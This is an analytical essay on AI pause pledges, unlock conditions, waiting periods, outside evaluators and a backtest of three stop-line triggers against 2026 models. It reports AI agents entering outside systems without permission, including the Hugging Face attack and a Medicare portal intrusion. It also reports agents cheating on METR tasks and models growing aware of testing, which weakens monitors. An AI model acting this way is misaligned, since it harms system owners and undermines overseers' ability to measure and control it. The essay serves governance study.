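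Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed pretraining even though it had dropped the pledge.

So a company may stop work even if it never promised to, and it may also withdraw a promise to stop before having to keep it. Anthropic's voluntary delay is encouraging evidence about its intentions, but it helps very little in predicting the company's next decision, because no measurement triggered the delay and nobody outside the company could have demanded it.

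### What must be shown before work resumes

OpenAI proposed three more unlock conditions between September and November. One is the monitoring milestone attached to Jakub Pachocki's common limits. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the September pause ended, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose safeguards at successive thresholds.

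| Proposal | What would unlock the work | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Critical level in OpenAI's framework | Specified safeguards | What meets the standard |
| Pachocki's common limits | A milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors | The milestone, how to measure it and who verifies it |
| Safety cases | An evidence-based argument about the risk of the training run | How strong the argument must be |
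| Altman and Brockman's thresholds | Proof of adequate safeguards, with monitorability first | The first threshold, who verifies it and the penalty for ignoring it |

International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters pointed out the gaps in Pachocki's proposal. A deeper problem is that the milestone, "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors", doesn't specify how well the successor must perform, so a developer could announce one that works worse than the original. A required catch rate would be harder to evade. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki also expects methods for auditing alignment to degrade further as models become more aware of being tested. A monitor that passed on last year's model may therefore fail on this year's, so testers should measure it on the model whose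 developer wants to cross the line.

A safety case can include more kinds of evidence than a single catch rate. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. But a safety case for training concerns a model that is still changing. If the evidence comes from an early version and new abilities appear partway through the run, the argument may no longer apply. The case should state the range of measured ability for which it holds, and training should halt when the model leaves that range. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

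Altman and Brockman's thresholds come closest to a general rule. Their criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They want a separate limit on how much more intelligent AI becomes than people. Safeguards alone wouldn't be enough to raise that limit, because they think even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control. The limit could rise as people's capabilities grow, which would require measuring people and AI on the same scale.

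Any condition needs a limit on the number of attempts to meet it. Suppose a monitor must catch at least 95 of 100 planted acts to pass. A monitor that catches 90% of such acts on average has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If its developer may try ten times, with a new set of acts each time, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 45%. An examiner should count every attempt and require a real change to the monitor before allowing another.

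### Waiting periods

A waiting period ends on a set date, so work can resume without anyone having to prove anything. Amodei proposes one to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version after training each model that "advances the frontier".

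The effect is easiest to see if each model needs its predecessor's help:

> models per year = 365 / (days to build + days to wait)

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait between model generations makes little difference while a model takes two months to build. If AI cut the building time to five days, the same wait would remove almost three-quarters of the generations. A 90-day wait would limit the total to about four generations a year, however fast the research became. Regulators could enforce a fixed wait without knowing how capable each model is or how much of the research it does, the two quantities that made speed-up thresholds hard to apply.

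The rule limits the number of steps but not their size, and people and older models can keep working during the wait. Lifland's model allows for some of this. It predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These are medians of wide distributions from one group's model. Still, the difference makes sense because the wait recurs with every new model, while the pretraining delay happens once and research continues during it.

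Someone must still judge which models the rule covers, because a developer could make many small improvements, none of them "significantly" greater than the last. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the rule covers every increment. The end of training also needs a definition, since a developer might use intermediate versions of a model without ever declaring it finished.

The hardest question is which work must stop. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research from its 14-day wait. A tool that detects cheating during training makes a model safer and probably also better at its tasks, so it could be classed as exempt or not. A stricter rule would start the wait for every new set of weights and permit only projects on a published list, with a log of each use. This would block some useful safety work, but it would also close the loophole and make the examiner's job much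 easier.

### Who decides and who can check

The companies still make most decisions about halting. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These people know the systems well, but they work for or govern the organisation that would lose out if work stopped.

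*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators in each company, much as banking supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to this, but thezvi finds that neither has provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

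The access matters because outsiders can hardly see a pause without it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software engineer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share-offering prospectus, filed on 26 October. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the post accepts that something in the schedule probably changed.

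The 14-day wait should be easier to check than the delay. To confirm a delay, an evaluator has to know when work would otherwise have begun, which means seeing a dated plan before the company changes it. To confirm the wait, an evaluator might need only the entries in the company's records for the end of training and the first research job that used the model. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or keeping such a log. An embedded evaluator with access to the job scheduler could do both without publishing any secrets.

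Auditors can confirm that a company wrote a risk assessment, but thezvi asks who would decide whether it was good enough, and doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. An auditor needs the power to withhold approval, and doing so has to halt something.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. He still supports giving the government this power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

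According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have needed to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A power that can be used only when harm is imminent leaves almost no safety margin, so it could serve as an emergency backup to a stop-line but couldn't replace one.

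The White House accord has no such force, because it is voluntary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits it with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Altman sees it as a route to common limits, since the companies agreed under it to establish standards and best practices. For now, they can use it to negotiate a stop-line but not to enforce one. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's November proposals differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI's relies on agreement among developers, with no specific role for governments, while Anthropic's relies on law.

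### Rivals who carry on

A developer that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. Amodei says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial concession. OpenAI reports a "real competitive cost" from its September pause, and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Fortune (2025) quotes a clause in OpenAI's framework about what the company may do if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics read the clause as permission for OpenAI to relax its own requirements.

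If legislation made every US company wait 90 days, the gaps between them would stay roughly the same and none would gain by refusing. How much a delay would hurt any one company is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Companies may not be able to fix this among themselves. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint promise not to train beyond some level could look like such an agreement, whatever its motive. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A government could set the limit itself or expressly authorise the companies to agree on one. Unilateral commitments carry less legal risk,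 and so would the single auditor in *Coordinated Pausing*, provided that each developer dealt only with the auditor. OpenAI's plan for agreement among developers seems more exposed to this risk than Anthropic's plan for a law, which would bind companies without any agreement between them.

### Whether slowing one country is enough

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says the US lead over them is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay US progress by 3.5 to 5 months, which would use up about 30% to 80% of that lead if Chinese developers kept their present pace. The loss may be smaller, since slower US progress gives others less to copy, and Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports.

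Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a domestic slowdown would gain too little time. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and no US lead is long enough for that. He would have the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

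Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI. But he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The disagreement is largely about how long the safety work will take. A domestic waiting period could supply a useful part of the time if a year is enough, but if the work takes ten years, the same rule would mostly serve as practice for an international one.

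Lifland also objects to making progress depend on safety improvements at each capability threshold, and prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap requires far fewer judgements about whether safeguards are adequate, but it would slow careful and careless developers alike and give neither a reason to build better safeguards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that the group's long-range plan puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but that in reality it may be good to start with domestic rules.

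## Three candidate lines checked against the models of 2026

Before adopting a stop-line, the people setting it can check how it would have applied to existing systems, much as investors backtest trading rules on past prices. The check takes little effort and can reveal practical defects, such as reliance on a measurement that nobody publishes until months after it is needed.

Whoever runs the check should settle the line's full wording before looking up any results. The list of systems must include those that nobody measured, because otherwise missing data could be mistaken for evidence that a system never crossed the line. For each crossing, the check needs to record the date the system crossed the line and the date somebody could have known. It should also use the figures available at the time, since a later correction couldn't have helped anyone decide.

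The three lines below are illustrations chosen for this exercise, and nobody has proposed them:

- **Perplexity line:** a base model's log-perplexity, its average error in predicting text, falls below 0.80 on OpenAI's published scale.
- **Horizon line:** METR's best estimate of an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, exceeds 8 hours.
- **Conduct line:** an agent enters a real outside system without permission, and someone confirms it. Break-ins that human attackers direct don't count.

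The reference point is July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Log-perplexity below 0.80

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores OpenAI published for 13 of its base models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

OpenAI's post gives only a few of the scores in its text, so the date of the crossing has to be estimated. Microsoft's comparison puts the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 0.82, and Willison (2026) records that a limited preview of Sol began on 26 June. At a decline of 0.156 a year, the trend would take 47 days to fall another 0.02, reaching 0.80 in mid-August. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, when the trend stood at about 0.79, so it was probably the first released model below 0.80, but only just. If it missed,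 the next candidate is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

Astra's hacking skills fit this estimate, because OpenAI associates scores below 0.8 with transformative results in cybersecurity. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that Astra solved 88.0% of a set of reverse-engineering tasks on its first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol.

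These are release dates, and a developer finishes a base model well before releasing the product built on it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the dates on OpenAI's chart as "release or evaluation" dates. OpenAI was already weighing evidence about Astra's hacking ability in August, so the base model must have existed by then. It may have crossed the line before the Hugging Face attack, but we can't tell from release dates.

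OpenAI could have known the score as soon as it tested the base model, but outsiders had to wait until OpenAI published the series on 22 November, 80 days after Astra's release.

The series also covers only one developer. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base is on the permitted side of the line, and Hindustan Times found no figures from other companies. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Nathan Calvin says he strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contains equivalent scores, though he has no inside information. If he is right, METR, an outside body, has already seen the scores needed to apply such a line to Anthropic.

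### A time horizon above 8 hours

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, is the first model of 2026 known to cross the horizon line. According to AIgazine, METR initially estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR logged a correction to its curve-fitting on 3 March, and the estimate is now about 12.0 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Both estimates are above 8 hours, so anyone could have known of the crossing by early March.

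The crossing is less certain than two estimates above the line suggest. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 8 hours or longer. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than that, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. METR (2026) also warns that errors in the human completion times probably inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One approach suggests that correcting these errors would lower the horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A 30% cut would leave Opus 4.6 at 8.4 hours, just over the line, and a 60% cut would leave it at 4.8 hours.

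Which model crosses first therefore depends on the standard of evidence. If testers go by the best estimate, Opus 4.6 crosses first. If they must be 95% confident that the horizon exceeds 8 hours, Opus 4.6 doesn't cross, because its confidence interval starts well below 8 hours. A precautionary rule would halt any agent that testers couldn't show to be below 8 hours, and would have halted an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder gives the upper limit of that model's estimate as over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise. The required success rate matters just as much, since Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes.

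GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, is the first OpenAI model known to have crossed the 8-hour line, but GPT-5.5 may have crossed it earlier, since METR has no time horizon for that model. All three of METR's estimates for Sol are above 8 hours, so Sol crosses the line however cheating is treated.

### One unauthorised entry

The earliest known crossing of the conduct line was the Claude incident in January, which Anthropic didn't find until August.

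In May, a Gemini model got into the systems of several companies, but this was confirmed only in September, at least three months later. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and the intrusion came to light in August, between six and ten weeks later.

The Gemini delay may include time when somebody knew about the entry but hadn't confirmed it, since a company can investigate for weeks before confirming anything. The important date for a stop-line is when the outside examiner finds out, because until then only the developer can require a halt.

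Agents from three developers had therefore crossed the line before the Hugging Face attack, and there is no public record of a halt in response to any of these crossings before July. The attack would probably have triggered the first halt under this line, because it became known within the month.

A line that counts only confirmed entries also gives an advantage to developers that search their records slowly, so it needs a deadline for the search. If Anthropic had reviewed all its test transcripts within 30 days, and the review had worked, it would have found the January incident by early March. Owners of the affected systems could shorten the delay further by reporting suspicious entries directly to the examiner.

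### Crossing and discovery dates

The table gives the earliest known crossing of each line, along with the Gemini and Medicare cases. All dates are in 2026.

| Line | Crossing | Discovery | Systems that could not be judged | Before or after the July incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity below 0.80 | GPT-6 Astra (probably), released 3 September | 22 November for outsiders | Claude, Gemini and most other developers' models; unreleased OpenAI models | After, by release date; unknown by training date |
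| 50% time horizon above 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, released in February | By 3 March | Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5; unreleased models without a published estimate | Crossing and discovery before |
| One unauthorised entry: Anthropic | A Claude model, January | August | Agents whose records nobody has searched | Crossing before, discovery after |
| One unauthorised entry: Google | A Gemini model, May | Confirmed in September | As above | Crossing before, confirmation after |
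| One unauthorised entry: OpenAI | An OpenAI agent, 18 June | August | As above | Crossing before, discovery after |

The horizon line gives the earliest usable warning, about five months before the Hugging Face attack. But it would have halted Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. Sol was the first OpenAI model measured to cross the line, in June, which left weeks at most to respond. An internal research model was mainly responsible for the attack, so halting work on Sol alone might not have prevented it.

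Anthropic would have had trouble defending a halt in February, because nobody yet knew about the January break-in and no public evidence showed that a halt was needed. The later discovery of the break-in shows that Anthropic's containment needed work at the time, but not that Opus 4.6 was dangerous because its time horizon exceeded 8 hours.

If the perplexity line takes effect at release, it comes too late for every break-in in the table, but 17 days before OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI could have gained more time by applying the line at the end of pretraining, before the training that turned the base model into an agent.

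Whether a halt on Astra was needed depends on which evidence one trusts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the company's most aligned, and in OpenAI's own test it did better than Sol, which the perplexity line would have let through. But Sol did better in AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks. AISI's result is a good reason for at least a temporary halt, especially because it came from outside the company.

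The conduct line detects nothing early on this record. Every halt it triggers has an evident reason, because each crossing is an actual intrusion. A halt could still last too long if the cause was a faulty network setting that engineers could fix and verify in a day.

### Moving each trigger once

Raising the perplexity trigger from 0.80 to 0.83 makes the line stricter, because models reach it sooner. The first model to cross it is then probably Sol, on 26 June, instead of Astra, on 3 September, which puts the crossing before the Hugging Face attack. A still higher trigger would catch GPT-4.5, from early 2025. Halting at Sol would have been partly justified, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, though not in self-improvement. But outsiders would still not have learned the score until 22 November, so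 raising the trigger helps them only if developers also publish sooner.

At the rate of progress since February, changing the trigger by 0.01 shifts the crossing date by about 23 days, compared with about 166 days at the earlier rate.

If the horizon line were set at 13 hours instead of 8, Opus 4.6 would have crossed it on METR's first estimate of 14.5 hours, then fallen back below it when METR corrected the estimate to 12.0. Anthropic would have halted in February and had grounds to restart in March, although the model hadn't changed. After the correction, a later model would be the first to cross. Sol would be below the line if its cheating attempts counted as failures and above it otherwise. The 8-hour line avoids both problems, but only because the estimates happen to lie further from it. Whoever sets a stop-line should specify in advance whether a corrected estimate can end a halt.

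The conduct line could require two confirmed entries by one developer's agents instead of one. OpenAI would then cross it with the Hugging Face attack in July rather than the Medicare entry in June. The known halt date would also move, from July to August, because the Medicare entry was the second to come to light. The change makes little difference for Anthropic, whose first search found three incidents at once. For Google, the result depends on whether entry into several companies counts as one event or several, which the rule would have to specify.

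### The limits of hindsight

These results come from very few cases. Even if a line had given warning before three out of three incidents, that would be weak evidence of its reliability, because a line that gives warning only 37% of the time has a 5% chance of doing so before all three.

The thresholds were also chosen partly with knowledge of the events they are checked against. OpenAI had already named 0.8 as the level below which transformative abilities appeared, so a threshold there was likely to look meaningful. An 8-hour threshold looks well placed partly because we know that Opus 4.6 measured at 12 hours. Someone choosing in 2025 would have known neither fact and might have picked 0.75 or 20 hours with equal confidence.

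The record of incidents is uneven too. Several earlier intrusions were discovered only after July, when companies had much more reason to search. If other companies searched as thoroughly as Anthropic did, they might find an earlier first crossing.

A backtest also can't show what a halt would have changed. Engineers at Anthropic might have used a halt in February to review old tests and find the January break-in. Or customers might have moved to OpenAI, whose agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Developers would also have trained differently if a line had been in force. A company facing a limit of 0.80 could have stopped pretraining at 0.81, and the published scores would then have shown no crossing.

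A better test would fix the wording and numbers now and apply them to the models of 2027. The people running it would need to publish every result, including which systems they couldn't measure, and keep the triggers unchanged until the trial ended.
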